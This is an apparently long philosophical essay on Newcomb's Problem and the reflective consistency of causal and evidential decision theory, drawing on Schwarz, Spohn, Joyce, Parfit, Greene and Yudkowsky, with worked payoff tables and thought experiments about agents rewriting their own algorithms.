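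At first an evidential agent values the Yankees bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet at −$0.70. But before she bets, an infallible adviser will tell her whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 to her and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So she now prefers the Yankees bet, but she knows that she will prefer the Red Sox bet whatever the adviser tells her. Her preference between the same two bets changes, and a difference between acts and commitments does not explain the change.

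Causal agents also face a harder case, Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the Predictor expected the agent to take one box and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, but before learning what the closed box contains, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total depends on both her choice of boxes and her bet.

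| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If she could settle both choices at once, she would never plan to bet that the prediction was right, because the first row is worse than the fourth in both columns, and the third is worse than the second. But when it is time to bet, she is almost certain that the prediction was right, so she bets that it was. Both choices come after the prediction, so her influence on the Predictor can't explain the difference between her plan and her bet. Between the two choices, she learns nothing except what she has just done.

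Schwarz explains the difference by what the agent controls. When she chooses a plan, she controls both acts together, but when she acts, she controls only the present one and has to treat her later choice like another person's. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can each choose as well as possible and still reach a result that is worse for both, and Schwarz sees no more reason to fault the agent for the combination of her acts than to fault the players for theirs. He calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose it from all the possible plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each step. Under the version of causal theory he prefers, the plan she could rationally choose differs from the one she could rationally implement if she may also toss a coin whose result the Predictor can't foresee. She could rationally plan to let the coin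 decide how many boxes to take and then bet that the prediction was wrong. Once she faces the choices one at a time, she should take one box and bet that the prediction was right.

The early choice is not always more profitable. If the Predictor is equally likely to have expected either decision, the plan with the coin is worth $75, the average of the second and fourth rows. The agent who takes one box and bets that the prediction was right expects nearly $125. We therefore cannot determine whether a person should trust the plan or the act by comparing how much money each earns.

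These arguments largely clear the causal agent of dynamic inconsistency in Newcomb's Problem, but they do not make her reflectively consistent. She wishes for a different algorithm precisely because early and late choices have different effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether this wish counts against her theory. She could have had an expected $900,000 if she had been able to bind herself on Monday. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, this doesn't count against the rule. Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

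### Spohn's reflexive models

Wolfgang Spohn objects instead that the causal agent in the first case has the wrong causal model. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box on Tuesday as well, though by his own account he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976. If he is right, they have no reason to wish for another algorithm on Monday.

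In the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a scientist offers a person $10,000 if she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the reward depends only on the scan. At noon she will have no reason to drink, whatever the scanner found. If she foresees this, it seems she can't sincerely form the intention.

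Spohn thinks the puzzle arises because standard models leave out the decision itself. They contain variables for acts and other events, and treat an act as having no causes within the model. He adds a third kind of variable, a decision node, which stands for the whole state of belief and desire that leads to an intention. A model with such nodes is reflexive, because the agent who uses it thinks about the causes of her own acts. In the toxin puzzle, a decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the later drinking. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, the rational decision is to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon the agent drinks without further thought.

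He treats Newcomb's Problem in the same way. The agent's decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act:

prediction ← decision → act

With the 90% Predictor, ordinary causal reasoning now values deciding on one box at $900,000 and deciding on both at $101,000, the same values the standard causal agent assigned to the two algorithms on Monday. In this model d is 0.8 on both days, and the choice of act now agrees with the choice of algorithm.

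Spohn then derives an ordinary decision model from the reflexive one. He replaces the decision node with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow runs backwards in time, but it represents only their common cause, so he does not have to suppose that the act changes the past. He also removes any arrows that lead into the act, since the agent is about to choose it. Maximising expected utility in the resulting model means taking one box.

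Spohn distinguishes this from evidential decision theory by counting a correlation between an act and an earlier event only when the decision itself produces both. He imagines a gene that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone with the desire should smoke, as causal theorists have always held. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke. By this reasoning, a reflexive causal agent takes the vanilla in Newcomb's Soda, because her decision did not cause her to drink either soda. She would also commit to vanilla beforehand, so she has no gap in that case either.

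In Newcomb's Problem, whether the agent takes one box or two depends on where the model places her decision. Before Spohn, the philosopher Ellery Eells included the decision in his account of the problem, but he supposed that some earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. An agent who knows her own state of mind then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction, so his agent takes one box. This requires the decision to come before the prediction.

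In the usual story, however, the agent first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of her. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation only reveals this to her. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's Problem, though he thinks the toxin puzzle doesn't raise the same difficulty.

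The concession limits what the reflexive model can do. Suppose a person is still undecided when the Predictor looks at her, and she makes up her mind only on Tuesday. Her decision then causes her act but not the prediction, so even under the reflexive model she should take both boxes. On Monday, though, she would have preferred to be already committed to one box. Early and late choices therefore still differ, now because of when she makes her decision. A page on Spohn's later research project at the University of Konstanz describes whether to commit early or decide as late as possible as itself something to be decided.

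Spohn's argument is more convincing where other people can see what someone has decided. In the project outline of *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he observes that decisions have effects besides the acts they cause, because people reveal their states of mind in speech, gestures and facial expressions. On his account, committing oneself in advance means letting others see that one has already decided. A negotiator who has decided to walk away from a bad offer may therefore receive a better one, even if she never has to walk away.

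Spohn's objection shows that we must specify which version of causal decision theory we mean before calling it reflectively inconsistent on Newcomb's Problem. But the objection does not save the agreement requirement. The standard formula, which gives the prediction the same probability whatever the agent does on Tuesday, is still a decision algorithm, whether or not we call it causal decision theory. Anyone who uses it on Monday to choose between algorithms will prefer one that takes a single box. The Allais player's wish for another algorithm does not depend on any causal model of her decision, so adding a decision node would not change it.

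## Judging an algorithm by its outcomes or by its decisions

A causal decision theorist can evaluate a rival algorithm in two ways. In the outcome test, she uses her present beliefs to predict how people who run the rival will fare compared with people who run her own algorithm. In the decision test, she imagines making each of the rival's decisions herself and marks the rival down whenever a decision looks wrong by her present theory.

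The outcome test and the decision test usually give the same result. A commuter will reject a rule that sends her out on her bicycle in heavy rain, whether she predicts how wet she would get or imagines choosing the bicycle at her front door. The results differ in Newcomb's Problem. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, an algorithm that takes one box earns an average of $799,000 more than the causal theorist's own algorithm, so it does better on the outcome test. But it fails the decision test because it leaves $1,000 behind whatever the closed box holds.

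Someone who used only the decision test would satisfy the weaker form of the agreement requirement, since her decisions never look wrong by her own theory. Yudkowsky denies that any law imposes the agreement requirement, because an algorithm can also choose by the outcome test.

### The Transparent Newcomb Problem

The tests disagree more sharply in the variant from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), where subjects open the closed box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Gibbard and Harper imagine a million subjects and a Predictor with an excellent record. About 990,000 subjects find the box empty and take the $1,000. The other 10,000 find a million dollars in it, and all but 100 of them leave the $1,000. Those who leave it explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires.

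Gibbard and Harper count these 9,900 people as irrational by both causal and evidential standards. They put the utility of the million at 100 and the utility of the million plus the thousand at 101. Once a person holds the million, her choice can't affect whether the box was full, and it can't be evidence about it either, because she is already certain. So the evidential theorist, who takes one box in the original problem, takes the $1,000 here.

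Gibbard and Harper use the new case to challenge a popular argument for one-boxing, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" If the argument is good, they reason, it should apply equally well there, since people disposed to leave the $1,000 tend to become millionaires. But then a person who already has her million should turn down another $1,000 that she could simply take. They find this absurd and conclude that something must be wrong with the argument.

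In their figures, 10,000 people found a million. Those who also took the $1,000 ended up with $1,001,000 and the rest with $1,000,000, so the takers did better than others who had the same money in front of them. We could instead group all the subjects by how they would respond to a full box. The story does not settle how the other 990,000 would have responded, but the Predictor's record suggests that nearly all of them would have taken the $1,000. If all of them would have, there were 990,100 takers, who averaged about $1,101, and 9,900 leavers, who got $1,000,000 each.

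A person choosing an algorithm before the Predictor examines her would care about the second comparison. At that point, both a causal and an evidential agent would choose an algorithm that leaves the $1,000, so evidential decision theory is reflectively inconsistent in this problem, though it is consistent in the original one. Yudkowsky claims that an agent following any reflectively consistent theory would leave the $1,000. He is right about agents who consider the problem early enough and care only about money. But once a person has seen the million, even the outcome test favours taking the $1,000 if she considers only what would follow from changing her algorithm now. The tests give different answers only if she considers what happens to people who already had the algorithm when the Predictor examined them.

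### Changing theories by the decision test

Yudkowsky replies that the outcome doesn't make leaving the $1,000 absurd, because people who run an algorithm that leaves it get rich. He objects that nobody could ever change theories under the decision test, because it makes the current theory the standard of perfection by definition. He adds that the effect is the same as if people valued their present algorithm for its own sake.

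This is nearly right for someone whose standard is an explicit theory. Suppose she scores each algorithm by counting the problems on which it picks an option that her theory ranks below another. Her own algorithm always scores zero, so a rival can at most tie, perhaps by reaching the same decisions faster or by settling cases in which her theory is indifferent.

But philosophers who argue from cases usually compare a theory with their intuitions, and the two can conflict. An evidential theorist may find it obvious that she should chew the gum in Solomon's Problem and give up her theory for that reason, in which case inspecting a decision has changed her theory. Yudkowsky answers that an intuition of absurdity comes from a person's built-in way of making choices, so anyone who relies on the intuition assumes that this way is already optimal. Natural selection, which is fallible, produced it.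 On this amended version of his charge, the decision test lets people revise their theories but never the intuitions they use to judge those theories.

Yudkowsky compares the situation to physics, where students learn that space is curved even though it seems flat to them. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have experimental evidence about the shape of space. Both sides in this dispute already agree about who ends up with the money, and no further observation would tell them whether leaving the $1,000 is rational. Yudkowsky also admits that his own paper sometimes argues from how foolish a decision seems. He advises constructing an agent that systematically becomes rich and then seeing whether its algorithm offers a coherent view of decision theory, though he does not regard this as a strict rule.

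### Rachel and Irene

Causal theorists can defend two-boxing by arguing that a theory of rational choice ranks the acts open to a person, and that how well people of her type tend to do is a separate question. James Joyce makes this case in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His version of Newcomb's Problem, which Preston Greene quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), uses a bank deposit and a thousand-dollar bill instead of boxes. On Friday, a psychologist who is good at predicting people's choices predicts whether a person will accept the bill when he offers it to her on Monday. He deposits $1,000,000 in her bank account that day if he expects her to refuse, and nothing if he expects her to accept. On Monday, he offers her the bill.

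*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reproduces a dialogue between Irene, who has refused the $1,000 bill and is rich, and Rachel, a causal decision theorist who has taken it. Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse, and that, knowing this, she had good reason to think the million was not in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get.

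Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, because being that type would have made her rich. But he denies that she thereby concedes anything about her choice. Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and Rachel between nothing and $1,000. In wishing to be Irene's type, Rachel wishes for Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice.

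Rachel would prefer a different algorithm but stands by the decision her own algorithm makes. Yudkowsky says no law forbids this, so a causal theorist can accept his remark about algorithms and still take the money.

Yudkowsky also thinks Rachel's position is untenable because, he holds, a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. His advice to her is "Just do the act you envy." A rational person might envy someone's genes if money were being handed out for genes. But here the money goes to anyone the psychologist expects to refuse, however she reaches that decision, and Rachel could have refused too.

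It isn't clear that Rachel envies only the choice. Suppose the psychologist is right 90% of the time. One refuser in ten then gets nothing, and Rachel does not envy her, although she made the same choice as Irene. Rachel would most like to be one of the few takers he misjudged, since they have $1,001,000. She envies the deposit, and by Monday it was too late for anyone's choice to cause it. Yudkowsky could answer that these exceptions are just luck, and that among people the psychologist judged correctly, only the refusers are millionaires. Rachel has already granted this, but she denies that refusing on Monday would have put the million in her account.

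Yudkowsky also raises the stakes. In this version, a parent's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The open box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the closed box may contain one with a 95% chance. He expects many readers to now feel tempted to take only the closed box, and suggests that they should then revise their idea of what is reasonable. But Rachel's argument does not depend on how much is at stake. If the extra serum does no harm, taking it can only improve the girl's chances, whatever the closed box contains.

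Schwarz agrees with Rachel that it matters what options people have. He imagines a dinner where guests with a record of endorsing causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while those who endorse evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would treat this as evidence for their theory. He concludes that comparing how well people do is relevant only if they all face the same choice. One difference from Joyce's case is that the host feeds people according to the theory they endorse, whereas Joyce's psychologist responds only to the choice he expects.

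*Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe likewise complains that the boxes in front of Erica held more money. She then develops a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth a person's choices create in the long run, rather than the wealth she has. Erica has more money than Chloe but admits that taking both boxes would have made her $1,000 richer.

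### Rational irrationality

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the inference that Rachel rejects, that if it is best to be a certain type of person, it is rational to act as that person would. On his view, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests to have. He was mainly concerned with promises. If other people can tell that someone breaks her promises whenever she would gain by it, they will leave her out of agreements that would have benefited her. She is therefore better off being trustworthy, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational for her to keep a promise even when she would gain by breaking it. He called this theory constrained maximization. As Stephen Darwall explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), Gauthier held that it is the correct theory of rational conduct as well as one that people should accept.

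Derek Parfit argued against this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). His best-known example is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat, but giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber can see that threats no longer work and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone.

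Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug but irrational to burn the manuscripts. A theory can therefore recommend acquiring a disposition to act irrationally without being refuted. Gauthier objected that the mad acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now only do harm, but Gauthier has to call them rational because they still come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this conclusion very hard to believe.

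In his second example, two men live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. The first tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb, and the second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier originally accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat too, because the second man had good reason to acquire his disposition. He later required that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit answered that the disposition might have saved the man's life in the past, in which case Gauthier's revised view would still imply that it is rational for him to ignore the threat and die.

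Gauthier could avoid this result by counting only dispositions that benefit a person at the time she acts. But he would then lose his defence of keeping promises that one could break quickly and in secret. The same dilemma arises in the Transparent Newcomb Problem. A disposition to leave the $1,000 gets a person the million by influencing the Predictor. By the time she sees the million, that benefit is in the past, and the disposition will only cost her $1,000. The disposition supports leaving the $1,000 if past benefits count, but not if only present benefits do.

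Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's first argument for his theory. Gauthier began with the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that this theory implies that people should believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his own was true. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe a different one. Kagan pointed out that the two theories are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's must be false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. Parfit adds that a belief can benefit the people who hold it without being true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

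Kagan's objection would also apply to anyone who argued that one-boxing is rational because causal decision theory recommends becoming a one-boxer. That argument needs a further premise, such as Pettigrew's norm that a correct theory must permit its own use. Yudkowsky partly recognizes the problem, and asks why a reader who was never a causal theorist should care which algorithm a causal agent would adopt. He says he has shown only that causal decision theory is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones, not that it is irrational. He hopes to justify calling one-boxing rational by finding a more general theory that rests on appealing principles of its own and includes causal decision theory as a special case.

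Parfit's examples refute the general principle that acts are rational whenever they come from an advantageous disposition. They less clearly refute a narrower principle about predicted choices. David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack even though retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier replied that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that such a policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. This is plainly true of the burnt manuscripts, since the robber doesn't care about them. But the Predictor pays for the act it predicts, and if it never errs, nobody who takes the $1,000 also gets the million. A one-boxer can therefore agree with Parfit about the manuscripts and still think that the case of the boxes is different, though she would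 need a separate argument for the difference.

### Success-first decision theories

Greene offers such an argument. He calls a decision theory "success-first" if its purpose is to connect rationality more closely with success, rather than to support a particular account of expected utility. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist, who tests a medicine by seeing what it does. The decision theorist uses thought experiments instead, and works out the results from the description of the problem.

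Greene takes this approach partly from Schelling's work on coordination. In one example, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they choose at random they win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so people win more often than they would by choosing at random. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is a rational one, "whatever its rationalization".

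In an experiment, we vary one thing and measure its effect on another. Greene argues that the two sides in Newcomb's Problem disagree about what to vary. The causal theorist varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. The evidential theorist also varies the act but lets the prediction vary with it. Greene varies the decision theory a person uses and holds fixed whatever that theory does not cause.

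| What the experiment varies | Newcomb's Problem | Transparent Newcomb Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, judged by what they cause | Take both boxes | Take the $1,000 |
| Acts, judged by what they are evidence for | Take one box | Take the $1,000 |
| Decision theories, judged by what they cause | Take one box | Leave the $1,000 |

Greene prefers to vary theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals. Once we remove these differences, he suggests, the people who tend to do best are the most rational. He also rejects the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that it rewards predicted one-boxing. In his view, someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational people end up poorer.

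His test does not favour everything correlated with success. In Egan's Smoking Lesion, a version of the chewing gum case with harmless smoking in place of the gum, a person's decision theory has no effect on whether she has the condition that causes cancer. Following a theory that rules out smoking therefore only deprives her of a pleasure, so Greene concludes that she should smoke.

Greene says that the experiment begins when a person can first adopt a decision theory. If the Predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory could not have influenced it. He says an experiment on this case would test whatever process produced her, not her rationality. His defence of one-boxing therefore does not cover every version of Newcomb's Problem.

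No existing theory entirely satisfies Greene. McClennen's resolute chooser takes one box if she resolved to do so before the prediction, but in the usual story she first hears of the problem after the prediction has been made. Meacham's "cohesive" theory avoids this by telling an agent to follow the strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. But if she judges strategies by what they cause, her choice depends on whether the prediction is still in the future. Suppose a nearly perfect Predictor makes its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. From her initial beliefs, she would choose to take one box only if she gave a probability above about 0.001 to the current time being earlier than that. Greene doubts that anyone without evidence could have a definite probability for this.

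His experiments do not show that we should vary theories rather than acts. He bases that claim on the idea that rationality should not be a handicap, but Rachel denies this when she says that she acted rationally and ended up poor. *Richness and rationality* (2018), an article in *Synthese*, concludes that the argument from riches leads to deadlock and does not refute causal decision theory.

### What the two sides agree on

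Both sides accept most of the facts about who gets rich. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that taking both boxes is rational even when they are transparent, but that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. When he taught Newcomb's Problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the Predictor will supply the million, and they agreed that this reasoning also applied to transparent boxes.

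Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that anyone who can make such a commitment before the prediction should do so. But he describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. If he is right, a person who leaves the $1,000 because of an earlier commitment is not making a rational choice when she leaves it. Yudkowsky wants an agent who needs no commitment, because she decides with an algorithm that leaves the $1,000 even when she sees the million.

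Both sides therefore grant that a causal agent who thinks about the problem before the prediction is made will prefer an algorithm that takes one box. They disagree about whether this preference counts against taking both boxes afterward. Joyce and Schwarz say it does not, because the agent prefers that algorithm for its influence on the Predictor, which the act can no longer influence. Yudkowsky and Greene say it does, because they judge an act by how well people do if their algorithm selects it. Yudkowsky sees some appeal in the principle that we should not act as if we controlled what we cannot affect. But he denies that the two sides are only arguing about the word "rational", since people who agree on everything else may still choose differently when the boxes are in front of them.

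## Flawed algorithms that approve of themselves

People can be content with very bad algorithms, so users' contentment with an algorithm doesn't necessarily count in its favour, whether or not the causal agent's wish for another algorithm counts against her theory.

### The alphabetiser

An agent who always takes the option whose description comes first in alphabetical order will choose "a dollar" over "a thousand dollars". She chooses between decision theories the same way, by their names. In a footnote, Yudkowsky remarks that no decision theory comes before "alphabetical", so she is consistent under reflection.

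Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* makes the same point, even though this weakens one argument for the theories it defends. Logical decision theories, a family that includes Yudkowsky's, tell an agent to decide as if she were choosing her algorithm's output everywhere it appears. One argument for them is that agents who use them do not wish they used a different theory. Arbital concedes that alphabetical decision theory also has this advantage and is very simple. It compares theories to maps. Good maps of the same city agree with one another, but wrong maps can agree too, and a map that shows only an equilateral triangle is simple but useless.

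Whether the alphabetiser keeps her own algorithm also depends on which names are on the list. Yudkowsky suggests offering her "Abby's decision theory", a much better theory whose name comes before "alphabetical". She would switch to it, so she is not consistent for every set of candidates. But she would switch because of the name, without having noticed anything wrong with her old algorithm. If the list had also contained "Aaron's coin", a theory that settles every question by a coin toss, she would have chosen that.

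Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can argue with the alphabetiser, because she does not choose options for their consequences. He describes getting her to adopt Abby's theory as reprogramming a strange computer system, and says there would be an agent to argue with only after that.

### Valuing one's own algorithm

A causal agent who wants only money would pay up to $799,000 on Monday for a rewrite that makes her take one box on Tuesday. Yudkowsky imagines another causal agent who is proud of reasoning causally and values it more than any amount of money. She makes the same calculation and turns down the rewrite without regret. Her consistency is trivial because it comes only from her attachment to the algorithm.

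Let b be the dollar value she places on keeping her algorithm f, and let W count only money. She is content with f if W(f, f) + b is at least W(f, g) for every alternative g. With the 90% Predictor and a possible $1,000,000 in the closed box, this requires b to be at least $799,000. If the box could hold only $600,000, rewriting her algorithm would gain her 0.8 × 600,000 − 1,000 = $479,000. So if b is $500,000, she would keep f when the prize is $600,000 but give it up when the prize is $1,000,000.

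If b is large enough, she will be content with any algorithm of this kind, however badly it decides. Her contentment is evidence of what she values, but not of how well the algorithm serves her other aims. She isn't confused, though, because if she would rather be a causal reasoner than a millionaire, she gets what she wants by refusing the rewrite.

### The satisficer

A satisficer approves of its own algorithm because its standard is so low. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values each paperclip at one unit and is content with an expected utility of 9. It stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. A maximiser with the same values would keep making paperclips. If its utility had an upper limit, it would keep counting its paperclips to become more certain of how many it had.

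This satisficer would approve of a successor of its own type, but it would also approve of a reckless one with a 10% chance of making a hundred paperclips and a 90% chance of making none, because the expected utility is 10. Its approval of its own design shows only that the design reaches the threshold. In the extreme case, a theory that permits every option approves of every design, including its own.

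Low standards can also lead someone to keep an algorithm that costs her a lot of money. Suppose a woman follows the causal formula when she chooses between boxes, but accepts any algorithm worth at least $100,000 when she chooses between algorithms. She expects $101,000 from her present algorithm in Newcomb's Problem, so she is content with it even though a rewritten one would be worth $900,000. If her threshold were $200,000, she would want the rewrite. With either threshold, she would take the same boxes on Tuesday if she kept her algorithm.

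### Abby's four lotteries

Yudkowsky's Abby decides sensibly except when she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the first in alphabetical order. He gives her these lotteries:

| Lottery | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Eight percent chance of winning $100 | $8 |
| Fifty percent chance of winning $1,000 | $500 |
| Ninety percent chance of winning $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Ten percent chance of winning $10 | $1 |

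Abby takes the 8% chance of $100 because "eight" comes alphabetically before "fifty", "ninety" and "ten". No other choice feels sensible to her. She may even have turned this into a principle, which she calls alphabetical dominance and tests by imagining herself in other situations with four options.

But she also believes that extra options should never leave her worse off, since she can always decline them. Without the 10% chance of $10, she would have three options and would take the lottery worth $9,000. Adding that fourth option, worth $1, therefore costs her $8,992 on average. She notices that her principles conflict and begins to wonder about her algorithm.

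Suppose a friend asks her to choose between her present algorithm and the same algorithm without the rule about four options. She has only two options, so she compares what each would earn her. The new algorithm would earn her $9,000 and the old one $8, so she prefers the new one.

Suppose the friend instead offers her four algorithms, one for each lottery, and describes each by the lottery it takes. Abby again has four options, so she picks the algorithm whose description comes first, which takes an eight percent chance of $100. If the friend adds a fifth algorithm, which picks a lottery at random and earns $2,377.25 on average, Abby goes back to comparing earnings and picks the algorithm that takes the 90% chance.

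| Algorithms on offer | How Abby compares them | What her choice is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two | By their earnings | $9,000 |
| Four | By the alphabet | $8 |
| Five | By their earnings | $9,000 |

Abby might ask whether she should consider two algorithms or four when she reflects. Her friend can reply that this is itself a choice between two ways of reflecting. Abby will compare their consequences and choose to consider two.

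Even then, she may not change what she does. Yudkowsky allows that she might agree it is better to be someone who takes the $9,000 lottery and still find taking it absurd. She would then be much like Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000 but takes it anyway.

### When reflection repairs a flaw

Abby can rely on reflection to repair her algorithm only if the flaw doesn't affect her choice between algorithms. In the earlier notation, let F be the set of problems on which algorithm D chooses badly, and let P be one of them. An agent can rely on D to replace itself with an algorithm that does better on P only if M(P, C), the choice between the algorithms in C, lies outside F. Abby's F contains only problems with exactly four options, so M(P, C) lies outside it unless C has four members. The alphabetiser chooses the same way on every problem, so her flaw affects every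 choice between algorithms.

An active flaw can still correct itself by luck. If the friend had labelled the four algorithms "best", "second", "third" and "worst", Abby would have picked the best one for a bad reason. The alphabetiser would be lucky in the same way if she adopted Abby's theory.

Besides the flaw being inactive, Abby needs accurate beliefs about what each algorithm would earn and a standard by which $9,000 is better than $8. According to Yudkowsky, people who reject their own Allais preferences on reflection are in a similar position.

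Arbital draws a related distinction between faults that a self-improving machine would probably correct and faults that it would not. A machine that plays poker badly can see that playing better would serve its goals. But a machine with an unreasonable prior, the set of probabilities it starts from before it has any evidence, will use those same probabilities to judge any alternative prior. Similarly, a person who wrongly thinks that rain is 80% likely will also be wrong to expect an assistant who agrees with her to pack more sensibly than one who thinks it is 20% likely.

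### After the prediction

Suppose a causal agent wants only money and first thinks about Newcomb's Problem on Tuesday, with the boxes in front of her. Let p be her probability that the closed box is full.

She could now rewrite her algorithm so that it takes one box. But the rewrite would come too late to affect the prediction, so its only effect would be to make her leave the $1,000. Keeping her algorithm is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 and changing it is worth 1,000,000p. She could also change how she chooses between algorithms, so that she no longer thought it too late to switch, but then she would switch and again lose $1,000. At every higher level of choice, she would compare the same two amounts and get the same answer.

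A causal agent would even undo a safeguard she had paid for. In Arbital's example, she pays $100 before the prediction for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. If she unexpectedly gets the chance after the prediction, she will pay another $100 to send him away, because she can then take the extra $1,000. She will do so even if she believes the Predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty.

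Yudkowsky illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a black hole is heading for Earth and the boxes hold devices for deflecting it instead of money. A bystander begs the causal agent to take only the closed box. The agent agrees that it would have been better for humanity if he had adopted another algorithm in advance, and regrets that he did not think of it in time. He can also see that it would be better to be someone who switches in the moment, but when the moment comes, becoming such a person seems absurd to him.

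Yudkowsky says that from a one-boxer's perspective, this is a blind spot, and he compares it to Abby's. A friend can get around Abby's blind spot at any time by offering her a different number of algorithms. The bystander could have helped the causal agent only by reaching him before the Predictor did. Asking him to reflect on how he reflects does not help either, because it also comes too late.

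Yudkowsky sees some hope of persuading the agent if he has conflicting intuitions, as people do. The bystander could appeal to the principle that a prudent person should not do worse by having more options. Abby violates this principle when someone adds a fourth lottery, and the causal agent violates it when he expects to do better if he cannot take both boxes. But this appeal would not persuade an agent who is "causal to the core", such as a formal system.

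The comparison with Abby does not show that taking both boxes is a mistake. Abby gives different answers about the same lotteries at the same moment, depending on how many algorithms her friend mentions, and she has no reason to think this number matters. The causal agent's answers differ because only a rewrite made before the prediction can influence it. A causal theorist can therefore say that what Yudkowsky calls a blind spot is accurate knowledge of what the agent can no longer change. If taking both boxes is a mistake, though, reflection after the prediction will not correct it.

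### Son of CDT

Even an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and reflects early enough will not always take one box. Logical decision theorists call the algorithm she would adopt "son of CDT". Arbital illustrates it with an agent who gains the power to rewrite herself at 7 a.m. Suppose two Predictors each offer her a pair of boxes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | The first Predictor scans her brain, makes its prediction and prepares its boxes |
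| 7 a.m. | She rewrites her algorithm |
| 8 a.m. | The second Predictor scans her brain, makes its prediction and prepares its boxes |
| 9 a.m. | She makes her choice from each pair of boxes |

Each Predictor is right 90% of the time, and the first can foresee the rewrite and what she will do after it. At 7 a.m., she reasons that the rewrite will influence the second prediction but not the first. She therefore chooses an algorithm that takes both boxes from the first Predictor but only the closed box from the second.

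The table compares three algorithms she might run from 7 a.m. onwards, where p is now the probability that the first Predictor's closed box is full. The last column gives the average earnings of people who run each one.

| Algorithm | Its value to her at 7 a.m. | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes each time | 1,000,000p + 102,000 | $202,000 |
| Son of CDT | 1,000,000p + 901,000 | $1,001,000 |
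| Takes one box each time | 1,000,000p + 900,000 | $1,800,000 |

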